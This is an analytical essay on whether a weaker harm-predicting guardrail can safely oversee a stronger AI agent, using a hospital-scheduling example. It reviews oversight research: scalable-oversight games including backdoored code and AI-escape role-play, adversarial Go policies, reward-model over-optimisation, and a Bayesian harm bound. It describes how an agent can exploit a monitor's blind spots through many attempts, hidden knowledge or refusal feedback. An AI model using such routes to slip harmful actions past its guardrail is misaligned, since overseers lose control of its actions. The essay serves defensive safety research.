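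*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, also distinguishes knowledge from computation. It separates the gap between the posterior and reality from the gap between the trained predictor and the posterior. More data can narrow the first gap, and more computing can narrow the second. Neither addresses the number of attempts, which depends on who chooses the questions.

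### Plans that work through unknown facts

The case against weaker predictors draws on an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. His *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) calls an agent uncontainable, relative to an observer, if the observer cannot hold all the agent's possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Uncontainability also depends on the domain. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, but the novice can still be sure that it won't knock the board over.

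The usual argument that a weaker predictor can't foresee a stronger agent's plans is that the agent is smarter. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. This is a good argument against foreseeing what a stronger agent will propose, but a guardrail's predictor is shown the proposal and only has to work out what would happen next.

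Yudkowsky's stronger version of the idea does apply to guardrails. In strong uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know, in strategies that the observer would not recognise as successful even after seeing them. His example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person might well understand a scheme to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution without a demonstration or explanation, because they don't know the facts that make it work.

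Yudkowsky's example is about foreseeing success, but a predictor has to foresee harm. The same ignorance can prevent it from foreseeing either. Several early refrigerants were poisonous, and someone who did not know the machine contained a refrigerant could not have predicted that a leak would poison the household.

Applied to a guardrail, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent knows a fact that the predictor lacks.
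2. Because of that fact, some actions are much more harmful than the predictor estimates.
3. One of these actions serves the agent's objective better than any harmless action does.
4. The agent ranks actions using everything it knows, so it proposes that action, and the guardrail lets it through.

Step 1 is hard to deny in a domain as complicated as a hospital, but easier to avoid in a narrow one. Yudkowsky points out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play perfectly too. He adds that this holds only while the agent is confined to the game, and that every computer running a game is part of a much more complicated world.

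Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Missing facts can also make a predictor overestimate harm. If the hospital's predictor has no information about a backup copy of the bookings, it will block harmless deletions. A predictor can also account for a fact that it rates as only possible. In the chemotherapy example, the guardrail blocked the rule because it gave a 5% probability to the theory that some duplicates were real treatments. So a predictor that gives even a small probability to a link between bookings and drug orders may be good enough. The danger arises when none of its theories include such a link, just as none of the 11th-century householder's theories involve a refrigerant.

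Step 3 is the assumption that harmful actions benefit the agent more, which is false for some tasks. The argument is therefore a reason to expect more misses as the knowledge gap widens, but it does not prove that every weaker predictor fails.

### Refusing whatever the predictor does not understand

One objection is that the householder could refuse to install a machine that nobody can explain. A guardrail could likewise block every proposal whose effects the predictor cannot trace, and it would then be safe no matter how much the agent knew.

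The drawback is that the house stays hot. If the predictor can trace the effects of 70 out of every 100 harmless and useful proposals, this policy rejects the other 30. The rejected proposals are probably more useful than average, because people employ a strong agent largely for ideas they would not have had themselves. A novice who vetoed every grandmaster move he didn't understand would veto many of the best ones. The loss also grows as the agent improves, unless the predictor improves with it.

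The policy also fails, as abstention did in the chemotherapy case, when the predictor is confident but has misunderstood the proposal. The householder might mistake the drawing for an odd sort of cupboard and approve it. Deleting old placeholder bookings looks like routine housekeeping, and the predictor can trace its effect on every appointment, so it has no reason to abstain. Refusing strange proposals makes such errors a larger share of those that remain, because the harmful proposals that still pass are the ones that look ordinary. Predictors that act on the worst plausible theory make refusal more systematic, but they too need at least one theory in which the rule does harm.

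### Is it easier to check a plan than to find one?

Yudkowsky describes strategies that people "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand". Only the last is a problem for a guardrail, because the agent imagines and invents the plan itself. The argument for a weaker predictor is that checking a plan takes much less ability than coming up with it.

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 can divide by each prime in turn and will succeed at the 24th, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, fitting 400 patients into a timetable without clashes may take a long search, but one pass through the finished timetable shows whether there are any.

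In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano claims that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was responding to Yudkowsky's view that people could not check advanced AI systems' contributions to problems such as alignment research. He presents the claim as practical experience and doesn't argue for it at length. The claim also concerns people judging research, which they can usually discuss, test and send back before relying on it.

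Christiano argues that a predictor can make up for a large computation gap, because an agent might go through a million ideas before it finds a good one, and the predictor can then spend all of its computing on that one. He also doubts that the knowledge gap will be as large as Yudkowsky expects. AI systems might understand things only slightly better than people do, or even understand less and compensate with much higher speed. A smaller knowledge gap would favour the guardrail, since missing knowledge is harder to make up for than missing computing.

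But in the same essay Christiano is most optimistic about training an agent against a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with it, rather than against a fixed judge. He writes that probably no reward function one could actually build would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that checking is often hard. His evidence is the things in his house, including his keyboard, desk, chair and refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find unnoticed flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws.

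One of his examples is also an air conditioner, a portable one with a single hose. These machines blow indoor air out through the hose, which draws warm outside air into the house. A buyer in the 21st century knows what an air conditioner is for and can feel the cold air coming out of it, but may still not notice the problem.

Wentworth argues that people cannot safely delegate the job of making a system safe if just one property necessary for its safety is hard to verify, even when the easily checked properties are all fine.

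Several readers replied that Wentworth had changed the question, because Christiano claims that checking is easier than making, whereas Wentworth's examples show that checking is not easy. One said that testing whether a chair is comfortable is easier than building a chair. Wentworth answered that an awkward chair or desk often causes no discomfort until hours later, and that even then it takes some investigating to find out why one's neck hurts.

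Both claims can be true, but a guardrail depends on the absolute one. If the predicted effects of a scheduling rule are wrong, it doesn't help patients that predicting them was easier than inventing the rule. The hospital's question also resembles the one about the sore neck, because the managers want to know what will happen over ninety days. Another reader of Wentworth's essay listed ideas that had looked good until people built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Some of the problems took decades to discover.

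Christiano's standard also allows for some failures. An auditor who catches a good part of the fraud can deter it, because a fraudster who is caught loses money or goes to prison. But an agent that loses nothing when the guardrail refuses a proposal can try again, and a checker that catches 99% of harmful proposals lets through about one in every hundred.

### Proofs have certificates, and forecasts usually do not

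In the best examples of easy checking, the answer comes with a certificate, which is extra information that lets a fixed procedure confirm a true claim and that nobody can produce for a false one. The certificate for the claim that 8,633 is not prime is its pair of factors. The certificate for a theorem is a proof written out so that a simple program can check each line.

A certificate removes all three parts of the capability gap. The program that checks the proof needs no knowledge beyond the axioms and rules. Its running time depends on the length of the proof, not on how long the proof took to find. If the axioms and the program are sound, the program rejects every attempted proof of a false theorem, however many the prover submits.

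A forecast seldom comes with a checkable proof, because no document about a scheduling rule can list everything the rule will affect. Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI approach requires proofs, but they cover only what happens in a world model. If the model leaves out the pharmacy, a valid proof can show that deleting placeholder bookings is safe in the model, even though in reality patients would lose their medication.

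It is easier to confirm that a rule can cause harm than to confirm that it can't. An agent could demonstrate harm by running the rule on a copy of the hospital's systems and pointing to the cancelled drug order, and a fairly weak predictor could follow the demonstration. But a guardrail has to confirm that a rule does *not* cause harm by any route. This requires either ruling out every route or searching for harmful ones and finding none, and the weaker the searcher, the less convincing an unsuccessful search is. A second, equally capable system could do this job, but then the guardrail as a whole would no longer be weaker than the agent.

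People can also require the agent to submit only proposals that the predictor can check. No procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but it is easy to write programs that plainly do, and a checker can accept those and reject everything else. The hospital could require a proof that a rule never touches the cancer clinic's bookings, which a simple program could check however capable the agent was. Such requirements help when people know which routes to harm they want to close, but in the hospital's case nobody had considered harm through the pharmacy.

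An explanation can help a weaker predictor, but it gives less assurance than a complete proof. Yudkowsky's householder sees only a sketch of an air conditioner, and would understand much more with some help, such as compressing air in a pump, feeling it grow warm, and learning the rest in similar steps. Bengio and colleagues compare the statements that their Explainer proposes to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would. But a complete proof fails if it omits a necessary step, whereas an account of how an air conditioner works can be true in every sentence without mentioning that the refrigerant is poisonous. An agent that writes the explanation can choose to leave out facts like this.

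### "At least as smart"

When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he told The Guardian that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World. He was explaining why LawZero would need donors, governments or AI companies to fund training at the scale of the leading models. A paper he co-wrote that year sets the same requirement, which may seem to rule out weaker predictors.

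Bengio's later statements are less strict. In his April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that the agent could outsmart a guardrail with much less computing and data behind it. Bengio agreed, but added that a guardrail doesn't need as much computing because it specialises in predicting harm. When Wiblin later estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would double the total computing cost, Bengio called that roughly right. These answers are compatible if the guardrail has to match the agent at predicting harm but can be worse at everything else.

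The benefit of specialising a predictor depends on the harm it has to predict. The hospital's predictor doesn't have to invent rules, write code or work out which rule frees the most slots, so it needs less computing. But it still needs knowledge of anything that might connect a rule to a missed treatment, including the software, the pharmacy and patients' habits. When harm is defined this broadly, specialisation probably reduces the computing needed more than it reduces the knowledge needed. For a narrower question, such as whether a document explains how to make a particular poison, it may reduce both.

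Bengio also said that companies monitoring their agents today face a dilemma. A small network trained to recognise harm may not be as smart as the agent, which could then find a loophole. A full-scale language model may be smart enough, but its training has given it goals of its own, so nobody can be sure it is honest. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic, which by his reading of its documents used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself because other models were worse at the task. He thought a much less intelligent but independently built judge might be more likely to raise the alarm, and Bengio agreed completely. Bengio expects even an early guardrail that falls short of his theory's conditions to reduce the risk somewhat and so buy time.

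LawZero cannot currently afford to match the leading models. Wiblin reports in his written summary of the interview that it has raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and that a model at the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and to fine-tune existing ones, but fine-tuning gives up the mathematical guarantees.

The attempts gap would remain even if the predictor matched the agent in knowledge and computation. The earlier example in which the risk reached 63% did not require the agent to know more than the predictor. Yudkowsky makes the related point that agents less competent than people overall can still be unpredictable if they search among options that people have difficulty handling. A predictor that is "at least as smart" on average can therefore fail to foresee the plans of an agent that makes many attempts or considers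 unusual options.

Bengio's long-term plan to train the agent and guardrail as one neural network would greatly narrow the gap between what the two know, but the agent could still make many attempts to exploit the guardrail's errors.

### What a design that tolerates a gap would have to show

In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant (2018) calls a system robust to relative scale if its safety does not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. His example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another, the verifier, looks for problems in them. If developers strengthen only the suggester, it may find plans "optimized for taking advantage of the verifier's weaknesses". Garrabrant distinguishes this property from robustness to scaling up, where a system stays safe as it becomes more powerful overall, and from robustness to scaling down, where it doesn't rely on being powerful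 enough.

Garrabrant presents this as a concept to keep in mind and does not claim that every design must have it. He allows that people may have to depend on systems without it, and says they should then be careful not to push those systems too far. For a guardrail, that means stating how large a gap it can tolerate and showing that it is safe up to that point.

The requirement is easiest to state for attempts. Let r be the probability that one of the agent's candidate actions is harmful and passes, and N the number of candidates. The probability that at least one harmful candidate passes is at most N × r, even if the predictor's errors are correlated. To keep the risk below a limit ρ, it is therefore enough to show that

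r ≤ ρ / N.

With ρ at one in a thousand and a million candidates, r must be at most one in a billion.

However, r depends on the agent as well as the predictor. If the agent computes for longer, more of its candidates may fall in the predictor's blind spots, which raises r even though the predictor hasn't changed. So developers would have to show that r stays below the limit when the agent uses, say, a hundred times as much computing on each candidate. Researchers have begun to measure how well oversight works as the gap between an agent and its overseer widens.

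Knowledge has no obvious unit of measurement. Developers could withhold some facts from the predictor, such as everything about the pharmacy system, give them to the agent, and count how often the guardrail blocks the harmful plans that use them. A high block rate would be encouraging, but the test would cover only the facts that somebody thought to withhold.

If the predictor abstains more often once the gap exceeds the stated limit, the hospital gets fewer new rules, and its managers can see that something is wrong. If it keeps giving confident estimates instead, the number of approvals looks normal while the share of harmful ones rises.

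A reader commenting on Garrabrant's post doubted that robustness to relative scale matters as much as the other two kinds, since there is no general reason to expect the parts of a system to differ much in power, especially if developers train them in the same way. This is a fair point about what the agent and the guardrail each know, and it supports training them together. It is less reassuring about how many plans the agent can try, because whoever runs the agent can raise the number of candidate plans from ten to ten million without retraining anything.

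## What has been measured about the gap between agent and predictor

To state how large a gap between agent and predictor a guardrail can tolerate, developers need to know how quickly oversight deteriorates as the gap grows. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of overseer, including reward models, Go programs and language models that inspect code. Each of these judges what another system does, and that system gains from the overseer's mistakes, but none is a consequence predictor in a guardrail.

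### Overseers and opponents on an Elo scale

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini. They scored skill in Elo points, the rating system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

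The Guard wins half the games when the ratings are equal, one in eleven when it is 400 points behind, and ten in eleven when it is 400 points ahead.

The researchers gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, fitted to the results of every pairing. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and measured how much its game ratings rise with its general rating. They expect a game rating to stay flat below some minimum of general skill, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays perfectly.

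| Game | The Guard's task | Guard's rating as general skill rises | Houdini's rating as general skill rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden sixth player | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
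| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate who guesses is right half the time, so its much better figure is not directly comparable with the others. Wargames has the lowest estimate even though only the Guard improves with general skill, because the estimate depends on where the ratings start as well as how fast they rise. A Guard with at most a 9.4% chance of winning must start at least 390 points behind in that game's ratings.

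Backdoor Code has the least favourable slopes. Smarter opponents were more likely to produce a program that still worked and contained the flaw, but the Guard was as likely to catch the flaw in those programs as in a weaker model's. A more capable agent may likewise get more harmful actions past a guardrail simply because more of its plans work.

The estimates in the last column are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard beats a Houdini of equal general skill 10 times out of 11, and both ratings rise point for point with general skill. In a single step, the Guard beats a Houdini 400 points stronger 50% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both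 succeed 58% of the time. With three models in between, the overall rate falls to 52%.

For each game, Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gives the highest success rate, so their estimates are the most favourable that the fitted lines allow. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models they tested were only 274 points apart in general rating. All the models were from early 2025 or before.

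Backdoor Code comes closest to a guardrail because the Guard accepts or rejects a finished program. But the Guard only looks for signs of tampering and doesn't have to predict the program's effects. The Houdini could make up to five attempts at a working program before the Guard saw one, but it couldn't try again after being caught. The success rates therefore don't show how often an agent would succeed if it could keep trying until the Guard missed something, and such retries are what make a guardrail's rare misses dangerous.

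A guardrail also needs to win far more often than any of these Guards did. To miss only one harmful action in 10,000, it would need a 1,600-point lead in the relevant rating. Even that miss rate would give little protection against an agent that could make enough attempts.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo played well above the level of the best human players. Amateurs beat the opponent, though KataGo would easily beat those same amateurs. An Elo scale can't represent three players who each beat the next in a circle, because it gives each player a single number.

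KataGo resembles a consequence predictor in that it chooses moves by estimating how likely each position is to lead to a win. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive loss, so a rule that made it abstain whenever its estimate was uncertain would not have helped.

Giving KataGo more computation per move lowered the opponent's win rate only slowly. KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and 4,096 are enough to make it superhuman. The opponent's win rate fell to 82% at a million continuations and 72% at ten million, though Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of these settings. Examining ten million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The opponent had used about 14% as much computation in training as KataGo.

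The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as programs that share the weakness, so independently built predictors may make the same mistakes. The opponent trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the opponent's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

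The natural defence is to train the program on the positions it misjudges. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had already added examples of the misjudged positions to its training. The defended program never lost to the original opponent until that opponent was trained further against it. The opponent then won 92% of its games, and its extra training took only 8% as much computation as the defence. KataGo's developer added more examples, but another opponent still won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, even when that version examined 65,536 continuations per move. A different opponent exploited an unrelated weakness to win 91% of its games against the version of December 2023, which examined fewer continuations per move but still played at a superhuman level.

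For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training the program and training its opponent for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, the program usually learned to beat the opponent it had just trained against. But the last opponent still won 42% of its games against the final program, even when the program searched 65,536 continuations per move. A new opponent, not used in the nine rounds, won 81% of its games when the program searched 512 continuations per move, and training this opponent took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

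The third defence was to build the program with a vision transformer instead of the type of neural network that the other Go programs all use. This program played at a professional level but had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself and rarely meets an unfamiliar style.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its worst weak spot from 36,610 to 1,339, but a newly trained attacker found another weak spot, which accounted for most of its successful attacks.

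It is debatable how much of this applies to a hospital's guardrail. Go is easier to defend in some ways, because the rules are fully known, each turn offers a limited number of moves, and no hidden system, such as a pharmacy's, can make a prediction wrong. It is harder in other ways, because the researchers trained the opponent solely to beat one program and gave it a copy of that program to practise on. An agent whose only goal is to shorten waiting lists searches less directly for the guardrail's errors, and its developers can keep it from practising against the guardrail. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

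At the least, the results refute the idea that a predictor must be safe against an agent with far less general skill. They also show that a test's result can depend heavily on the opponent. The defended program looked perfect against the original opponent, but after more practice the same opponent beat it nine times in ten.

### How size affects over-optimisation

Reward models offer more systematic data, because researchers can vary their size and the amount of search freely. In the 2022 experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. Smaller ones, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its verdicts, and a language model was then optimised against them. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed

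gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more search before the answers got worse.

Under this formula, a modest improvement in the reward model lets the gain peak at a much larger number of drafts, because d grows very slowly, from about 2.4 at 1,000 drafts to 3.2 at 60,000. If the gain peaked at 1,000 drafts, halving β while α stayed the same would move the peak to about 50 billion. But the experiments stopped at 60,000 drafts, and the formula describes average quality, which can keep rising even when a few of the selected answers are very bad.

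The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both. This would be good for guardrails if it held generally, but the paper compares only these two sizes.

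*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length, which may partly explain why they are easier to over-optimise.

The 2022 experiments found no clear rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons the reward model learns from and K the permitted divergence. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that

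gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more search cannot raise this limit, and only more data can. Data raise it very slowly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only about 40%.

They tested the rule with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With error-free preference data, √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They used only one size of language model to write the answers, so their rule relates the reward model's data to the amount of search but leaves out the agent's capability.

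In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained writers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the preferences of judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which compared pairs of stories. A reference judge with 32 billion parameters rated the results. For a writer with 4 billion parameters, replacing a judge of the same size with a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the writer's best rating by 231 Elo points, so making a judge larger than the system it judges can help.

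The judges in that comparison gave only a verdict. With judges that wrote out their reasoning first, the writer's size made a difference. When the judge had 4 billion parameters, the two smallest writers kept improving until about step 460, near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 320. The largest writer, with 8 billion parameters, peaked around step 130 but reached the highest peak. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger writers may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner.

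The 2022 study located the peak by how far the language model had moved from its starting point, while the new one counts training steps. This difference could explain why their findings seem to contradict each other, because a larger language model might move further with each step. It is unclear why the judges that gave only verdicts did not show the same early decline.

Accuracy on a fixed test was again a poor guide to how good a writer a judge would train. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often on human-written stories than verdict-only judges did, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced a writer with a lower peak rating. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. The ratings should be read with some caution. In one setting, 94% of a highly rated writer's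 stories opened with the same line. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the writer trained by a verdict-only judge in 42, which is close to chance.

### An experiment that could determine the margin

None of these studies establishes what margin a consequence predictor needs. They measure how often an overseer wins a game or the average quality of answers, but a guardrail's safety depends on rare harmful actions that pass its threshold and bring the agent high reward. The studies also hold some of the relevant quantities fixed or combine them.

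| Study | Overseer's capability | Opponent's capability | Attempts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Up to 14 models | Up to 14 models | Not varied | Not varied |
| Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues | Search per move, extra training | Amount of practice | Mixed with practice | Results of practice games |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Two sizes | Up to 60,000 drafts | Scores, in reinforcement learning only |
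| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, amount of data | One size | Up to 8,192 drafts | None |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Mixed with training length | Preferences during training |

An adequate experiment would vary all four separately, in a setting where researchers can determine the true outcome of every action. Small games would be a good start. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play, and checks trained programs against exact solvers in Connect Four and Chomp. Researchers could reward an agent for certain moves and have a guardrail block any move that the predictor expects to give up a winning position. The solver would then identify every move that gave up a winning position but wasn't blocked. A simulated hospital with real scheduling software would be a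 more realistic second stage.

The experiment should vary the predictor's knowledge and computation independently, for example by changing the number of training games and the computing time per proposal. Each predictor's threshold should let through the same share of ordinary harmless proposals, say 95%. Otherwise a weak predictor could look safe because it rejects nearly everything.

The agent's knowledge and computation should vary in the same way. The Go results suggest that researchers should train a new agent against each predictor, because tests that reuse an agent trained to exploit an older version may badly underestimate the danger.

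To isolate the effect of the number of attempts, the agent would draft 1, 100 or 10,000 proposals before learning whether any had passed, and the software would execute the passing proposal with the highest reward. How steeply the risk rises with the number of drafts would indicate whether the predictor's misses are independent or clustered in blind spots.

The agent might get no feedback from refusals, learn only whether each proposal passed, see the estimated probability of harm, or train on a record of past refusals. With the number of submissions held constant, any increase in harm with more feedback would show how much faster the agent finds a blind spot when it can learn from the guardrail. A hospital could use this result directly, since its managers can decide how much feedback the agent gets.

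The main result would be the fraction of runs in which the executed action was harmful. For each agent, number of attempts and type of feedback, researchers could then find the weakest predictor that keeps this fraction below a chosen limit. The difference between that predictor and the agent is the required margin, which would probably differ for knowledge and computation.

Even a coarse version, with three levels for each of the four factors, would have 81 combinations. To be 95% confident that the harm rate in one combination is below 1%, researchers need about 300 runs without any harm, or 24,300 runs across all 81. For a limit of one in 10,000, the total is about 2.4 million. That many runs is feasible in Connect Four but would take a lot of computing in a simulated hospital, where each run may involve thousands of proposals.

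Developers would also want to know the margin for agents stronger than any in the experiment. They could test an extrapolation by using results from weaker agents to predict the result for the strongest available agent before running it. The 2022 reward-model study did this for search pressure. Its best-of-n formula, chosen using data from up to 1,000 drafts, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

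## Predictors that act on the worst plausible theory

Experiments can measure how often a predictor fails against the agents tested, but a stronger agent may find errors those agents missed. Another approach is to have the predictor report an upper limit on harm instead of its best estimate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a limit holds for every possible action at once.

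The argument starts with an imaginary committee whose members each have a theory of the world that fits the data. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm, the majority can outweigh the correct member's warning. If it uses the highest estimate instead, it never underestimates that probability, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct member's.

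### How the guardrail works

Real theories are not all equally credible, so the guardrail first has to decide which ones get a veto.

1. The predictor keeps a posterior over theories and updates it after every observation.
2. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
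3. For each proposed action, the predictor calculates the harm probability under every plausible theory and reports the highest.
4. The guardrail blocks the action if this figure exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the hospital's predictor has three theories about the rule that deletes duplicate bookings.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Harm probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates are clerical errors | 98.9% | 0.1% |
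| Some duplicates are courses of treatment | 1% | 40% |
| Deleting bookings also cancels drug orders | 0.1% | 70% |

The posterior average is about 0.6%, so an ordinary guardrail with a 1% threshold would allow the rule. With α at 5%, only the first theory is plausible, and the rule still passes. With α at 0.5%, the second theory is also plausible, so the predictor outputs 40% and the guardrail blocks the rule. With α at 0.05%, all three theories are plausible and the predictor outputs 70%.

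### A bound that holds for every action

The main result is Proposition 4.5. Let P(i\*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the probability of failure that the developers accept. If α < δ × P(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all times t and all actions x,

P(harm | x, data up to t, true theory) ≤ max P(harm | x, data up to t, theory i),

where the maximum runs over the theories i that are plausible at time t. In words, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the predictor never underestimates the harm of any action.

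The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. Misleading data can increase this number, but it does not grow on average. Suppose that two theories start at 50% each, so the inverse is 2. The true theory gives the next duplicate a 50% chance of being a treatment, and its rival gives it 90%. If the duplicate is a treatment, the true theory's probability falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, and the inverse rises to 2.8. If it isn't, the probability rises to 83% and the inverse falls to 1.2. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average inverse is still 2.

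Ville's inequality limits how far such a quantity can rise. If the quantity is never negative and does not grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If a share had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, people could expect to profit by buying it and waiting, which contradicts the assumption that its price does not grow on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ × P(i\*). Since α is smaller than this bound, the true theory stays plausible, and the maximum is at least as high as the real harm probability.

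In principle, this solves the selection problem, because whether the bound fails depends on the data and not on which action the agent picks. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the bound doesn't underestimate the harm of any action, so the agent has no such error to exploit. With δ at 1%, the bound has a 1% chance of ever failing, however many rules the agent drafts. By contrast, a predictor that misses one harmful action in 10,000 fails more often as the number of drafts grows.

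A guarantee for one action at a time would be much weaker. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a verifier for language-model agents that executes an action only if a lower confidence limit on its benefit is at least zero under every candidate causal graph (a diagram of what causes what). If the true graph is among the candidates, the verifier executes a given harmful action with a probability of at most, say, 5%. But if an agent submitted 100 harmful actions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass more than 99% of the time.

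The 2024 bound still allows small risks to accumulate. If each action has a 10% probability of harm and the threshold allows it, the probability that at least one of 25 actions causes harm is about 93%. The bound also uses harm probabilities based on the predictor's data, and the agent may have seen more. Suppose deletions cause harm only when the backup system is down, which happens on one night in 200, and only the agent can see whether it is down. A deletion then has a 0.5% probability of harm and passes, but an agent that submits deletions only when the backup is down causes harm every time. To prevent this, the true theory would have to include how the agent uses what it sees, so that proposing a deletion counted as evidence that the backup was down.

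### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior probability. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise, in which a predictor observes a fair coin but considers only two theories, for example that heads comes up 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The predictor becomes nearly certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. In the hospital, the guarantee fails if the pharmacy system connects bookings with drug orders and none of the predictor's theories includes that connection.

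*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can verify this condition independently, because developers would have to check that the predictor's theories describe the world well enough to foresee harm, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. This is a sound objection to relying on the guarantee, but the guardrail may still work when the guarantee doesn't apply. It blocks a harmful action if any plausible theory rates the action as dangerous enough, even for the wrong reason. For example, it could block the rule that cancels drug orders because one theory predicts that deleted bookings will confuse nurses.

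α must also be small enough. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below

0.01 × 10^-6 = 10^-8.

Developers don't know which theory is true, so they have to assume a lower limit on its prior. One in a million may be far too optimistic. Under a common kind of prior, a theory that takes L bits to write down has a probability of about 2^-L, so one in a million corresponds to only 20 bits, less than three characters of text. For a theory that takes 1,000 bits, α would have to be below about 10^-303.

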